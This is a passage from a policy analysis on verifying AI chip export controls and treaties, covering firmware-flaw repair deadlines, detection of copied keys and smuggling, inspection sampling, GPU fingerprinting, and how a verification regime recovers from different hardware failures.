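Suppose also that the slow owners need 60 days to update, that a rejected chip has to stop, and that the regulator is choosing between a deadline of 30 days and one of 90. The shorter deadline stops the slow owners' chips for 30 days. The longer one gives hostile owners another 60 days. A chip-day is one chip working for one day:

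| Hostile share of the 10,000 chips | Honest chip-days lost under the 30-day deadline | Extra hostile chip-days under the 90-day deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 297,000 | 6,000 |
| 5% | 285,000 | 30,000 |
| 25% | 225,000 | 150,000 |

If hostile users hold 1% of the chips, the short deadline is worthwhile only if a day of hostile use does at least about 50 times as much harm as a day of lost honest use. If they hold 25%, 1.5 times is enough. The regulator doesn't know the share, so it can't choose a deadline from this calculation alone.

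The case for a long deadline is that honest owners may be unable to comply sooner. Given the delays in the SGX survey, a 30-day deadline counted from disclosure would have passed before Lenovo released fixes for half of its products. It would be fairer to count from the date a fix is available for the owner's particular server. Owners may also want time to test an update they can't reverse. A foreign government might want to inspect it first, since a signed release can contain new restrictions as well as repairs. Petrie's licensing scheme, for example, would arrive as a firmware update.

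The case for a short deadline is that an attacker may need the flaw only briefly. An owner could copy the secrets from all of its chips, install the update on the last day, and look just like the owners of the other 90,000 chips. Publishing a fix also helps attackers find the flaw, and AI has made finding it faster.

The table assumes that rejecting the old version stops hostile owners' chips, but whether it does depends on the flaw. If the flaw lets an owner forge reports, rejection works because the owner needs the regulator to accept a report. If the flaw disables the usage limit, a hostile owner's chips keep running after the regulator stops issuing licences, while the chips of honest owners who are slow to update halt. A short deadline would then mainly punish honest owners, although it would give the regulator a list of owners to investigate.

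A regulator can apply different rules to different chips among the 10,000. It could immediately refuse to register any new chip with the old firmware, as the Secret Network did, and give registered chips longer. It could also issue three-day licences instead of monthly ones to chips that have not updated, and renew them while the owner makes progress. If one cloud company owns 9,000 of the chips, a phone call and an inspection may resolve most of the uncertainty.

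SGX.Fail advises developers to have a recovery plan before the next flaw appears. A regulator could likewise publish its deadlines for each kind of flaw in advance, so that owners can plan their maintenance and a foreign government is less likely to see a sudden deadline as a hostile act. Flaws that expose fused secrets should have the shortest deadlines, because an owner needs to exploit them only once per chip.

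## Which failures would a regime notice?

A regulator can set a repair deadline only for a flaw it knows about, and an owner who is exploiting a flaw has no reason to report it, so someone else has to find evidence of the cheating. As introduced in May 2025, the Chip Security Act would have required exporters to report credible evidence of diversion, tampering or unauthorised use, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. But some bugs leave traces only inside a building that the chip's owner controls, where an exporter may not see them.

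| What the owner does | Trace it may leave | Who could see the trace | How the owner can avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies a device key and moves the chip | One identity answers from two places | Whoever collects the location replies | Keep the real chip offline |
| Uses one copied key on many machines | One identity does more work than one chip could | Verifiers that pool their records | Copy more keys |
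| Disables a usage limit | More work or electricity than the licences allow | Electricity suppliers, or auditors who read a cloud company's bills | Unlock only a small share of the chips |
| Makes a chip sign false firmware reports | Often none outside the chip | An inspector who can read the chip's state independently | Remove the altered firmware before a visit |
| Disconnects a chip | Missed reports | The regulator, if reports are compulsory | Leave a decoy, or blame a fault |

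### One identity in two places

A regime can detect a copied key when two devices use it. Suppose a location server in Singapore gets a signed reply within 10 milliseconds, and half an hour later a server in Frankfurt gets an equally fast reply signed with the same key. Each signer must be within 1,500 km of the server it answered. The cities are about 10,300 km apart, so a single chip would have had to travel at least 7,300 km in 30 minutes, which no aircraft can do.

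Only someone who holds both replies would notice the duplicate. If NVIDIA ran the Singapore server and an auditor ran the Frankfurt one, each would see a normal chip. CSET's September 2026 report *Tracking AI Chips* recommends making a single body responsible for knowing where each chip should be and checking that it is there, even after several changes of owner. CSET's aim is to reduce non-compliance, but a single body would also be best placed to spot duplicates.

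A careful smuggler doesn't create duplicate identities that a regulator could see. If a decoy in Singapore answers every check and the real chip in Shenzhen never goes online, the regulator sees one identity in the right place. Duplicates are more likely to expose people who aren't working together. For example, a warehouse thief might use copied keys while the honest buyer is still using the chips, or a criminal might sell the same key to several customers.

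Numbering each report has the same weakness. Two devices that shared a key would eventually send the same number, which would reveal the copy, but an owner who had taken the real chip offline could continue the count on the decoy.

A key used on many machines is easier to catch. A month has about 730 hours, so if one identity signs records for 50,000 GPU-hours in a month, at least 69 machines must be using it. A network that accepts any genuine chip could use this test to limit the damage from a stolen key, if it records which identity did which work.

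### Work that no licence covers

When an owner disables a usage limit, the chip uses electricity for work that no licence covers. Ansari notes that data centres already meter their power and that a regulator could convert the readings into a rough estimate of how much computing was done.

Take a site with 10,000 chips that each draw 700 watts while working, and licences that cover 12 hours a day. Leaving out cooling and the power that idle chips use, the chips should consume:

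10,000 × 0.7 kW × 12 hours = 84,000 kWh per day

If the owner unlocked every chip and ran them all day and night, consumption would double, and the electricity supplier would almost certainly notice. But if the owner unlocked only 100 chips, consumption would rise by 840 kWh a day, or 1%, and a change in the weather could alter the energy used for cooling by more than that. Even a small unnoticed increase could power substantial work. According to Ansari, training BLOOM, an open language model from 2022, used about 3,600 kWh a day, which is about 4% of this site's licensed total.

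Power readings can't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, and Ansari found no published study of how often they would raise false alarms. Software that also uses data on network traffic and chip activity has identified AI training with 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against owners who disguise their work. Identifying the type of computing matters less for a simple usage limit, which counts every clock cycle whatever the chip is computing, so the regulator only has to rule out other causes of the extra power, such as ordinary servers in the same building.

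Cloud companies' billing records are a second check. The licences in this example allow 120,000 chip-hours a day, so if customers are billed for 150,000, some chips are running without a licence. Providers already collect these figures. However, each provider's records cover only its own customers, and they leave out companies that run their own data centres and owners who unlock chips for private use.

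A sudden drop in licence requests could also alert the regulator, because an owner who has disabled the limit no longer needs licences. A careful owner would therefore keep requesting them and leave them unused.

### Reports that always look normal

Cheating is hardest to notice when a chip stays in its approved building and signs false reports about its firmware. The chip passes location checks, only one device uses its key, and every report matches the list of approved firmware. Requesting reports more often doesn't help, because the extra reports match the list too.

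The regulator's best chance of noticing altered firmware is that another record contradicts the chip's report. For example, power readings may reveal a training run that the firmware hides. But an owner might install altered firmware and not use it yet, perhaps to be ready to run without limits if a treaty collapsed. Until the owner used it, the chip would behave exactly like an unaltered one, and no outside record would conflict with its reports.

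In such cases a regulator may have to rely on people who know about the scheme. Jacob Feldgoise, who co-wrote the CSET report, told the interviewer Tavenner that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that enforces export controls, already uses intelligence, industry tips and companies' voluntary disclosures. Indictments and news reports have exposed more than ten smuggling schemes. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. If the estimate is roughly right, enforcement has missed a great deal of smuggling that required no attack on a chip.

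### When silence is a signal

A location server can't distinguish a chip in a crate from a broken chip or one that a smuggler has unplugged. A missing report is evidence only if the rules require each chip to report by a certain time. *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* quotes a statement in which NVIDIA describes its fleet-monitoring tool as a "customer-installed software agent". If installation is optional, a regulator learns nothing from the fact that an owner hasn't installed it. NVIDIA now requires the agent for neoclouds outside the United States, so its absence at one of them is a reason to ask questions.

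The length of the reporting period also affects how easily a regulator can find smuggled chips. Suppose 100,000 chips must report every day, maintenance and network faults keep 1% of the honest ones offline on any given day, and smugglers have unplugged 100. The regulator would have about 1,100 silent chips to investigate, most of them honest. If it waited until a chip had been silent for 30 days, and only 0.1% of honest chips stayed offline that long, it would have about 200 to investigate, half of them smuggled. A larger share of its visits would then uncover smuggling, but the smugglers would have had a month's head start.

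Avellar (2026) points out in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that timing checks reveal little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse. According to Feldgoise, a new chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and each sale is an opportunity to divert it. A chip diverted on the way never sends its first report, so the reporting deadline should run from the date of export, and a named company should have to account for the chip until someone switches it on.

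A slow reply reveals almost as little about a chip's location as no reply. The farthest point on Earth from any server is about 20,000 km away, and light covers that distance and back in about 133 milliseconds, so a chip that takes longer to reply could be anywhere. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) observes that an owner who delays replies makes the range of possible locations suspiciously wide, which can itself serve as a warning. If a chip has answered in 8 milliseconds for a year and then starts to take 200, the regulator should at least ask whether its network connection has changed.

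### Registries and trade records

A regulator can notice a missed report only if it knows that the chip exists. IAPS recommends combining timing checks with a central chip registry. A useful entry would give the chip's serial number, public key, owner, approved site and last successful check. But the registry won't include chips that nobody entered, and it becomes inaccurate if owners don't report sales.

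Trade statistics can reveal diversion without relying on the chips or their owners. For example, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of matching exports. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz considers the gap consistent with large-scale smuggling. No root-of-trust bug could have hidden the gap. But the figures don't identify individual chips, they appear after the goods have arrived, and countries sometimes classify the same shipment differently, so they are better for choosing where to investigate than for proving a case.

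### How many chips to inspect

Inspectors can't examine every chip, so they examine a sample. The chance that they find at least one compromised chip is about:

1 − (1 − d × p)ⁿ

If a share *p* of chips is compromised and an inspector has a chance *d* of recognising a compromised chip, each inspection has a *d* × *p* chance of exposing one. The chance that all *n* inspections fail to expose one is (1 − *d* × *p*)ⁿ.

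If 1% of chips are compromised, the results are:

| Chance of recognising a compromised chip (*d*) | Chance of finding at least one in 300 inspections | Inspections needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 299 |
| 0.5 | 78% | 598 |
| 0.1 | 26% | About 3,000 |
| 0.01 | 3% | About 30,000 |
| 0 | 0% | No number is enough |

Once a fleet is much larger than the sample, its size hardly affects how much the sample reveals. With perfect recognition, 300 inspections are about as informative for 100,000 chips as for 10,000, so a small team could oversee a very large fleet. But the formula depends on assumptions that an owner can try to undermine.

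The calculation assumes that inspectors choose chips at random from all the relevant chips. Rehman objects that the House version of the Chip Security Act requires only "periodic" audits, which could give owners time to move incriminating equipment off-site. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, argues that inspections should be random or at very short notice, as nuclear inspections are. The objection is sound because if the compromised chips have left the building, *p* is zero for everything the inspectors see. A better method is to draw serial numbers at random from the registry, require the owner to produce those chips within hours, and count any missing chip as a finding.

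The formula also treats each inspection as an independent chance to succeed. That is reasonable if a physical attack leaves a visible mark on about half the chips, but wrong if it is uncertain whether the inspectors' test can detect the bug at all. In that case, the test will either work on every compromised chip or fail on every one. If there is a 50% chance that it works, the chance of finding a compromised chip in 300 inspections is half of 95%, or about 48%, instead of 78%. Inspecting more chips cannot raise that chance above 50%, but adding a different kind of test can.

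False alarms are also a problem. A test that wrongly flags 1% of good chips has a 95% chance of flagging at least one in a fleet of 300 good chips. Inspectors therefore need a second, more careful test before they accuse anyone.

Owners can also show inspectors something other than the real chips. BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* describes the use of non-functional replica servers to pass audits while the real chips go elsewhere. Counting servers won't expose a replica, but running a workload on it should. Remote video inspections are cheaper than visits, but Avellar warns that owners could stage them or generate the video with AI. If an owner did this, *d* could be close to zero even though the fraud is physical.

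### Reading a chip without relying on its reports

Soldering tends to leave marks, but a software attack leaves none on the outside of the chip. Some software attacks, such as forged EntrySign patches, also disappear when the power goes off, so an owner could destroy the evidence by restarting a server when inspectors arrive. If the inspectors then request an attestation report from the chip, they are relying on a mechanism that the owner may have corrupted. A software-only break can therefore reduce *d* to 0.01 or less, which makes 300 inspections nearly useless.

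To raise *d*, inspectors need ways to examine the chip that its firmware can't influence:

- **Reading the stored firmware directly.** Inspectors could connect their own equipment to the flash memory and compare its contents with the approved release. This would expose altered firmware that the owner had left in storage, but not code that exists only in the running chip.
- **Starting the chip on their own server.** With approved firmware and a short test licence, the chip should halt on time. If it keeps working, someone may have altered its wiring or fuses. This test would miss an attack that the owner's software has to repeat at each start.
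- **Reading the fuses through a separate circuit.** This could expose permanent changes such as those that the seed-extraction attacks on AMD's Milan processors make. The chip's designer would have to provide the circuit, and it must not reveal the device key.
- **Copying the memory of a running chip.** This is the most direct way to catch temporary code. It could also expose the owner's data, which confidential computing exists to protect.
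- **Taking chips to a laboratory.** A laboratory can look for damage and probe the circuits, but it may destroy the chip. At $30,000 each, destroying 300 chips would cost $9 million.

Each method has a gap, so inspectors would want to combine several and not announce which ones they will use. If a combination raised *d* from 0.01 to 0.5, the chance of finding a compromised chip in 300 inspections would rise from 3% to 78%. Doubling the number of inspections while leaving *d* at 0.01 would raise the chance only to about 6%.

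None of this exposes a copied key if the owner has put the real chip back undamaged. The chip runs approved firmware and stays within its limits, while the copy is on another computer. Inspectors could find only the physical traces of the extraction, if it left any.

### Pings compared with inspections

CSET's report is the most detailed public comparison of ways to find diverted chips. Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen considered physical, mail-in and video inspections, inventory software, and geolocation, including satellite positioning, estimates from network connections, and pings. They judged whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable.

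Only physical inspections and ping-based checks met all four criteria. The other methods fell short on security, and some also on accuracy or verifiability.

The team then simulated more than 10 million scenarios and estimated the cost of pings and physical inspections and how many diverted chips each would be expected to detect. Pings detected at least as many diverted chips per dollar as inspections in every scenario. CSET therefore recommends a central ping system, run by a certified third party, with inspections to follow up suspicious results. Avellar also suggests using timing checks first and sending inspectors when something looks wrong. BIS has few staff for the number of chips it oversees, so cheap automatic checks are attractive.

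In its summary, CSET warns of "significant shortcomings" in location verification that have received too little attention. CSET expects the method to produce leads and raise smugglers' costs, but Feldgoise says no one can know how much smuggling it would deter. R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026), a critical commentary on the Chip Security Act, cites the CSET report's further points that chips can lose their connection and that some export-controlled chips lack the security hardware that would prove their identity.

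R Street also compares ways to sign the reply. Signing in software costs least but is the least secure, while dedicated hardware is the most secure but would not cover chips already sold. CSET recommends firmware as a compromise, but a firmware flaw could let an owner forge a signature, or copy the key if the firmware can read it.

Hopper GPUs already sign challenges from remote verifiers, and those messages travel through the driver. R Street therefore goes too far when it objects that adding a network path to a chip's protected environment would create a vulnerability and defeat that environment's purpose. But new firmware commands do add places for mistakes, as Caliptra's flaws show. R Street also warns that attackers could overload or mislead the 39 to 500 timing servers that a global system would need, and that smugglers could choose places where the system's location estimates are ambiguous.

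If bugs in the root of trust let smugglers copy device keys, the cost comparison between pings and inspections depends on how many smugglers can do it. Suppose pings find ten times as many diverted chips per dollar as inspections when keys are secret. Pings would then stay ahead until smugglers had copied the keys of 90% of the diverted chips. But the smugglers who can copy keys are likely to be the best funded, and may include states, so pings could catch most smuggling schemes and still miss the ones that matter most.

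Combining the two methods can also leave a gap. If inspectors visit only where a ping looks wrong, an owner with a convincing decoy never gets a visit. A regulator should therefore send some inspectors to randomly chosen sites, even though those visits will find fewer smuggled chips per dollar.

### Recognising a GPU by its hardware

The GPU fingerprints that Tee and Happel presented at a workshop of the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) could expose a decoy that holds a copied key. To fingerprint an H200 GPU, a program makes the GPU's many small processors compete to read and increase a shared counter. Each processor records the number it read. Tiny manufacturing differences affect the order in which the processors reach the counter, so the order varies from one GPU to another. The program repeats this process many times and joins the results into one fingerprint.

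The server's random seed determines which threads take part and how long each waits before it races. The owner could replay an old answer, so the regulator could use each seed only once and would need many recorded answers for each GPU.

Recording the answers looks practical. Weekly checks for five years would need 260 seeds. At eight runs per seed and 2.9 seconds per run, as in the experiment, registering one GPU would take about 100 minutes. The regulator would have to guard the recorded answers, because anyone who stole them could pass the checks without having the GPU.

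Tee and Happel got their perfect score for paired runs on 24 H200s. Each chip ran the program ten times with each of two seeds. Eight of every ten runs served as the register and the other two as tests.

With so few GPUs, even that score leaves room for error. Its 95% confidence interval goes down to 98.5%, and at that rate a regulator checking 100,000 chips would misidentify 1,500 of them in each round. A larger fleet also contains more GPUs that might resemble one another. Tee and Happel expect to need more runs per chip as the number of chips grows, and they still have to show that fingerprints survive transport, restarts, ageing and temperature changes.

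A determined owner might speed up the test by overclocking the GPU, or run the program on millions of seeds and train a model to predict the GPU's answers. Tee and Happel propose developing many fingerprinting programs and keeping some in reserve, so that the owner can't prepare for all of them. But the regulator would have to run the reserve programs on each GPU before sale, so it couldn't add new ones later without getting the chip back.

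Some evidence suggests that GPUs differ in more than one measurable way. *Non-Uniform L2 Cache Latency Across the Streaming Multiprocessors of an NVIDIA L40* (2026) compared how long each small processor in a GPU takes to reach a shared memory called the cache. Two L40 GPUs had almost the same average, 277.5 and 277.8 clock cycles, but the pattern across their processors differed enough for a classifier to tell them apart every time. Two GPUs are far too few to show that the patterns would be unique among thousands. But the result suggests that a regulator could base fingerprints on different physical effects, so an owner who learned to predict one would still have to learn another.

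Fingerprints may work better in an inspection than over the internet. An inspector beside a server already knows where it is, so a few hidden milliseconds don't matter. The inspector could disconnect the server from the network before running the test, so that it can't forward the seed to a GPU elsewhere. This could expose a replica, a cheaper GPU in place of the registered one, or a decoy with a copied key. It would not expose a genuine GPU with altered firmware, because the fingerprint identifies the hardware, not the code it runs.

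## Which failures would a regime survive?

A regulator can use records, fingerprints and inspections to learn that something has gone wrong with a group of chips. Whether the regime survives depends on whether the regulator can then limit how many chips are lost and for how long, and find out which of the remaining chips it can rely on again. A chip counts as lost while there is at least one guarantee about it that the regulator can't rely on.

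Whether a regime survives losing chips depends on how many it loses and for how long. Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s, and Petrie and Aarne quote its report of 466 interruptions over 54 days of training. Running 16,000 chips for 54 days comes to 864,000 chip-days. At the same efficiency, 5,000 lost chips would take 173 days to do as much work, and 100,000 would take fewer than nine. A regime can therefore survive losing a few chips for years or a great many for a few days. Llama 3 dates from 2024, so a rule aimed only at today's most capable models could tolerate larger losses.

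*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that satellites reliably find data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. Petrie's off-switch is meant to protect about the same number of chips. A regulator that loses track of 5,000 chips may never find the building that houses them.

### One fleet and five failures

The table assumes a regime that covers 100,000 AI chips of one model, split equally among 20 owners. The regulator keeps a register of each chip's public key and approved site. It times pings that the chips sign with their device keys, uses its own computers to check the chips' firmware reports, and signs a 30-day licence for each chip that passes. The regulator's public key is part of the firmware, so an update can replace it. The table also assumes that a firmware fix takes 30 days to write and that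 owners then have 60 days to install it.

| Failure | Chips lost | How long | Can the regulator trust the rest again? | What still holds for the lost chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One key extracted on a bench | 1 | Until 30 days after discovery | Yes | Usage limit |
| Keys extracted by software from one owner's 5,000 chips | 5,000 known, 95,000 in doubt | Until 30 days after discovery, for the known chips | Only if an update can give them safe new keys | Usage limit |
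| Firmware flaw, with working rollback protection | Up to 100,000 | About 90 days | Yes | Location |
| Boot ROM flaw in the whole model | 100,000 | Until owners replace the chips | No | Only evidence from outside the chips |
| Stolen manufacturer or regulator signing key | Up to 100,000 | About 90 days if the chips can switch to a new key | Yes, if they can switch | Location and firmware reports |

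An owner who extracts one key can move that chip and leave a decoy in its place. The regulator may not notice for years, but five years of computing on that chip would equal only about 0.2% of the Llama 3 training run. Labour limits how many keys an owner can extract. At five hours per chip, ten technicians each working 2,000 hours a year could copy 8,000 keys in two years.

An owner who extracts the keys of 5,000 chips by software can send the chips abroad, answer every check from decoys and forward the genuine licences. When the regulator finds out, it stops issuing licences for those chips, and they halt within 30 days unless the owner has saved up licences. The other 95,000 chips are a harder problem because they have the same flaw. Their owners could extract keys the same way, and a report doesn't show whether anyone has copied the key that signed it. Inspectors can count these chips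 and confirm where they are on the day they visit. To rely on the chips' reports again, the regulator needs an update that gives the chips new keys an attacker can't calculate. An update can do this if the flaw exposed only a key derived for one firmware version, but not if it exposed the secret in the fuses.

Suppose a firmware flaw lets owners forge firmware reports and skip the licence check, but doesn't expose the device key. If the owners of 5,000 chips exploit it for 90 days, they gain 450,000 chip-days, about half the Llama 3 training run. That is a serious loss, but it ends at the update deadline, after which the regulator can trust a chip that reports the new version and signs with that version's keys. An owner who refuses the update can keep running unlicensed chips, but can't hide the refusal.

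A boot ROM flaw that also exposes the device key cannot be resolved this way. Petrie and Aarne cite an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that a generation of chips remains useful for frontier AI development for 2.7 to 3.9 years after the next generation launches. Nothing the affected chips report would be reliable during that time.

A regime can survive a stolen signing key if its chips can switch to a new one. Until they do, the thief can issue licences for every chip or sign firmware that doesn't need them. The boot ROM still measures what it loads, so forged firmware produces a digest that isn't on the approved list, provided the regulator keeps its own copy of that list. The regulator can also see which chips have switched to a new key and refuse the others. If the designers wired the old key into the silicon, or left no spare slot for another, the stolen key will work for the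 life of the chips.

### Registered chips in known places

The register confines a stolen key to one chip. The Georgia Tech researchers report that several blockchain projects have begun to adopt similar lists or location checks since TEE.fail. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, every network that published a response either already restricted who could join or started to, and none said it would stay open to anyone with a valid report.

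Google has made this easier for its own machines by publishing a registry of the servers it uses for confidential computing. A verifier can take the platform's identifier from an Intel report and look up whether the machine belongs to Google, according to Flashbots, an organisation that builds blockchain software. This check detects a key stolen from a server outside Google, but not one stolen from a server that Google owns.

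The main cost is checking that the entries are true. Proof of Cloud, an alliance set up for this purpose, relies on people to confirm each processor in person. In the essay, the Ritual engineer says this doesn't scale. That may be true for volunteers, but a regulator could afford it. At five minutes per chip, a full count of the imagined fleet, worth $3 billion at $30,000 per chip, would take about 8,300 hours, or four person-years.

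Registration doesn't help with a boot ROM flaw, because a registered chip in an approved building can still misreport its firmware. It also doesn't cover unregistered chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. The other 4.5 million, 45 times the size of the imagined fleet, include about 1.1 million attributed to China and an unknown number whose owners nobody has identified.

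Registers also need a way to recover after a theft. Under Intel's proposal, a processor's operator signs a statement of custody that refers to an identity, which changes when someone resets the processor to its factory state. Reports forged under the old identity then fail. But the reset doesn't repair the memory encryption, so a hostile owner could attack the processor again.

### Shorter licences and more signers

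With 30-day licences, the 5,000 moved chips could do up to 150,000 chip-days of work after the regulator had caught their owner. Three-day licences would cut this to 15,000, but the regulator would have to issue about 12 million licences a year instead of 1.2 million, and a fault in its systems that lasted more than three days would stop every honest owner's chips.

A licence can also specify the oldest firmware version it will work with, as Petrie and Aarne suggest, so that chips soon stop working if their owners don't install a fix. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes blocking chips whose owners don't install an update about every three months. These measures don't affect an owner who can already skip the licence check.

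Requiring several signatures protects against a stolen licensing key. In the earlier example, six of nine signers must sign each licence. If each signer has a 5% chance of having its key stolen during the life of the chips, and the thefts are independent, the chance that thieves get enough keys is about 1 in 870,000, compared with 1 in 20 for a single signer. But if all nine keep their keys in the same model of security module, one flaw could expose every key at once, and most of the benefit disappears.

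Shared control also raises the risk of a shutdown. If each signer has a 5% chance of being unable or unwilling to sign when needed, four or more will fail to sign about once in 1,600 times, which would stop the fleet. Ansari notes that nobody has built a prototype of this kind of shared control, and that its designers would still have to decide what happens when a signer doesn't respond.

Firmware needs the same protection. Petrie and Aarne propose that the chip accept an update only if enough of the agreed parties have signed it. Replacing the firmware completely would require more signatures than making a small change to its settings.

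### A second root of trust

A boot ROM flaw would do much less damage if a second root of trust also had to attest to the chip. Rezabek and colleagues, for example, use a separate security chip, but a regulator would need someone other than the owner to control that security chip.

Petrie and Aarne's supervising processor, which they call a *guarantee processor*, could fill this role. They also suggest fitting several from different manufacturers, which would run the same instructions and compare results. With three, a majority could overrule one that gave a different answer. They warn that each extra processor is another part somebody could use to sabotage the chip.

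Chips from rival companies can share flaws, since both may contain Caliptra's boot ROM. The regulator should therefore ask for separate designs as well as separate suppliers. The two roots also shouldn't hold the same secret, because a thief could then steal it from whichever was weaker.

Petrie and Aarne estimate that designing an open guarantee processor would take 10 to 40 person-years, and that adding new hardware to all leading chips might take one to four years. They roughly guess that developers would accept a cost increase of 1–2% normally, 5% if regulations required it, and 20% if there were high-level support. On $3 billion of chips, those increases would be $30–60 million, $150 million and $600 million. A second root doesn't protect against a stolen licensing key, because both processors would accept a licence forged with that key.

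### Enclosures that erase keys

Tamper response is meant to stop bench attacks before they yield anything. In the design Petrie and colleagues describe, sensors surround the AI chip and its guarantee processor. If someone breaks in, the device erases its secrets, including the key that signs its reports. It can also destroy many tiny fuses so the chip never works again. The detection circuits are separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can set them off remotely.

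Petrie and Aarne discuss other ways to disable the chip, such as a capacitor that applies a damaging voltage to it, or a reactive material that burns its surface. A battery keeps the sensors working when the power is off. They also suggest that each chip send a regular signal that all is well, so that someone investigates if the signal stops.

A sealed enclosure makes cooling and repairs harder. A modern AI chip gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, and the enclosure has to let that heat out without leaving an opening for tools. Hardware also fails often. At the rate Meta reported, a fleet of 100,000 chips would have about 54 interruptions a day. Not all of these would need repairs, but technicians couldn't open an enclosure to replace a faulty part. If false alarms caused one enclosure in 1,000 to destroy its chip each year, the fleet's owners would lose 100 chips a year, worth $3 million.

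The best existing enclosures protect small cryptographic processors. When Petrie and Aarne wrote in April 2025, four such devices had the highest rating under the US government's FIPS 140 standard. Nobody had publicly broken any of them, although researchers had broken an older IBM model. Even so, Petrie and Aarne think states could probably defeat the best enclosures, and they can't estimate the cost per device. No enclosure detects an attack that uses only software, so enclosures would not have helped with the 5,000 stolen keys or the firmware flaw.

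### Evidence from outside the chip

After a boot ROM flaw, a regulator needs evidence that doesn't depend on the chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes collecting it from the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world. A device on these cables computes digests of everything that enters or leaves and sends them to the verifier, while the owner keeps the original data. Later, the verifier picks some digests at random, and the owner has to supply the matching data to a secure facility. The facility reruns the work and checks that it matches what the owner declared.

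If the owner has misreported 0.1% of the records, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one. The owner can also check that the device isn't leaking secrets, because an optical splitter gives the owner a copy of every signal sent to the verifier. Neither side has to trust a processor the other supplied. There is a precedent in arms control. Under the START I treaty, the parties shared almost all the data their missiles transmitted during tests, along with any equipment needed to play it back, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary.

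Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. The owner would also have to store all the recorded traffic for as long as the agreement required. The method works only if guards or cameras ensure that no data leaves the building through another cable or by radio. It is meant to stop the results of secret work from getting out, so it doesn't directly prevent an owner from doing the work and using the results inside. It also reveals nothing about data centres the verifier doesn't know about.

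If even this evidence is in doubt, inspectors can switch the chips off. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a regime in which every chip is in a monitored building, inspectors keep checking that suspect hardware stays off, and complete shutdown is the last resort. They expect this to be enough for declared chips, because someone can cut the power to a whole building from one place. A shutdown would be expensive for honest owners. If $3 billion of chips lose their value evenly over four years, each idle day costs about $2 million. A shutdown also requires the host government's consent.

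### What standard should a chip meet?

Ansari would settle for evidence of tampering because he considers it economically implausible to alter the circuits of thousands of chips, though a state's laboratory can alter a few. He worries more about a backdoor inserted during design or manufacture, which would affect a whole production run.

A seal on the chip would reveal only one of the five failures, the key extraction on a bench, because the others leave no mark on it. Nuclear inspectors, whose work Ansari takes as his model, also account for material, visit sites and use cameras. The equivalent measures for chips would help after the theft of 5,000 keys or the discovery of a boot ROM flaw. He acknowledges that the comparison has limits. Radiation detectors can find nuclear material at a border, but no similar device can find chips, and the nuclear agency works only with the consent of the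 states it inspects.

Petrie and colleagues set a higher standard. They want enclosures that resist even highly motivated states and can disable the chip, though they concede that early versions "may need to compromise on security". Their full proposal handles the five failures better than the enclosure alone would. Compulsory updates deal with the firmware flaw, a group of states can share the signing keys, and the guarantee processor is separate from the AI chip's boot ROM. However, a permanent flaw in the guarantee processor's own boot ROM would bring back the original problem. Petrie and Aarne think it is enough if most actors would lose more than they gain by breaking the rules.

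Sceptics doubt that a chip can provide governance guarantees while a hostile state holds it. Rohlf (2024) comes close to this view, arguing that the mechanism must be nearly perfect to have lasting value, that an adversary will find and exploit any flaw, and that repairs are difficult when the adversary holds the device. He adds that the mechanism offers no protection unless every sufficiently powerful chip has it, because an adversary will use chips without it.

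The firmware flaw is a counterexample to the demand for near perfection. The regime recovers even after an adversary exploits the flaw, because the chip has a sound boot ROM and working rollback protection. Rohlf is right about boot ROM flaws and stolen fuse secrets, from which chips can't recover. He also says that an adversary should at least have to repeat an attack for each chip, which is in effect the test of number. His point about other chips agrees with Koopmanschap and Barten's conclusion that hidden computing capacity is where enforcement would fail first.

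### Catching smugglers and verifying a treaty

An agency trying to catch smugglers can accept imperfect chips. Losing 5,000 chips to stolen keys would add only about 1% to the two-year smuggling estimate Tavenner cites. Even a boot ROM flaw would only leave the agency with the methods it already uses, such as tips, trade records and inspections. Most owners are also companies with reasons to cooperate. NVIDIA, for example, is hiring a chief compliance officer and creating a post to oversee intelligence and national security work, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026). Ansari's standard is high enough for this purpose, and a register with random inspections is probably a better investment than a sealed enclosure.

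A treaty is harder to enforce because the suspected state controls the building, the guards and the law. Petrie and Aarne note that a state might also help to design the chips and plant a subtle weakness in them. A government also doesn't need to steal a signing key if it can order a company to use it. The Ritual engineer notes that in 2023 the US government issued more than 11,000 national security letters, which demand records and forbid the recipient to disclose the demand. Their use against a chipmaker's keys is speculative, but the possibility is a strong reason to require signatures from several states.

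The standard then depends on whether the treaty has to detect cheating or prevent it. Evidence of tampering can deter a state that cheats in secret, as long as inspectors have access, but not one that openly leaves the treaty. If such a state could unlock all 100,000 chips, it would need less than nine days to match the computation used in the Llama 3 training run, and other governments probably wouldn't have agreed on a response by then. Only chips that stop working on their own would slow it down, which is the best argument for Petrie and colleagues' higher standard. No published enclosure has been shown to meet that standard against a state.

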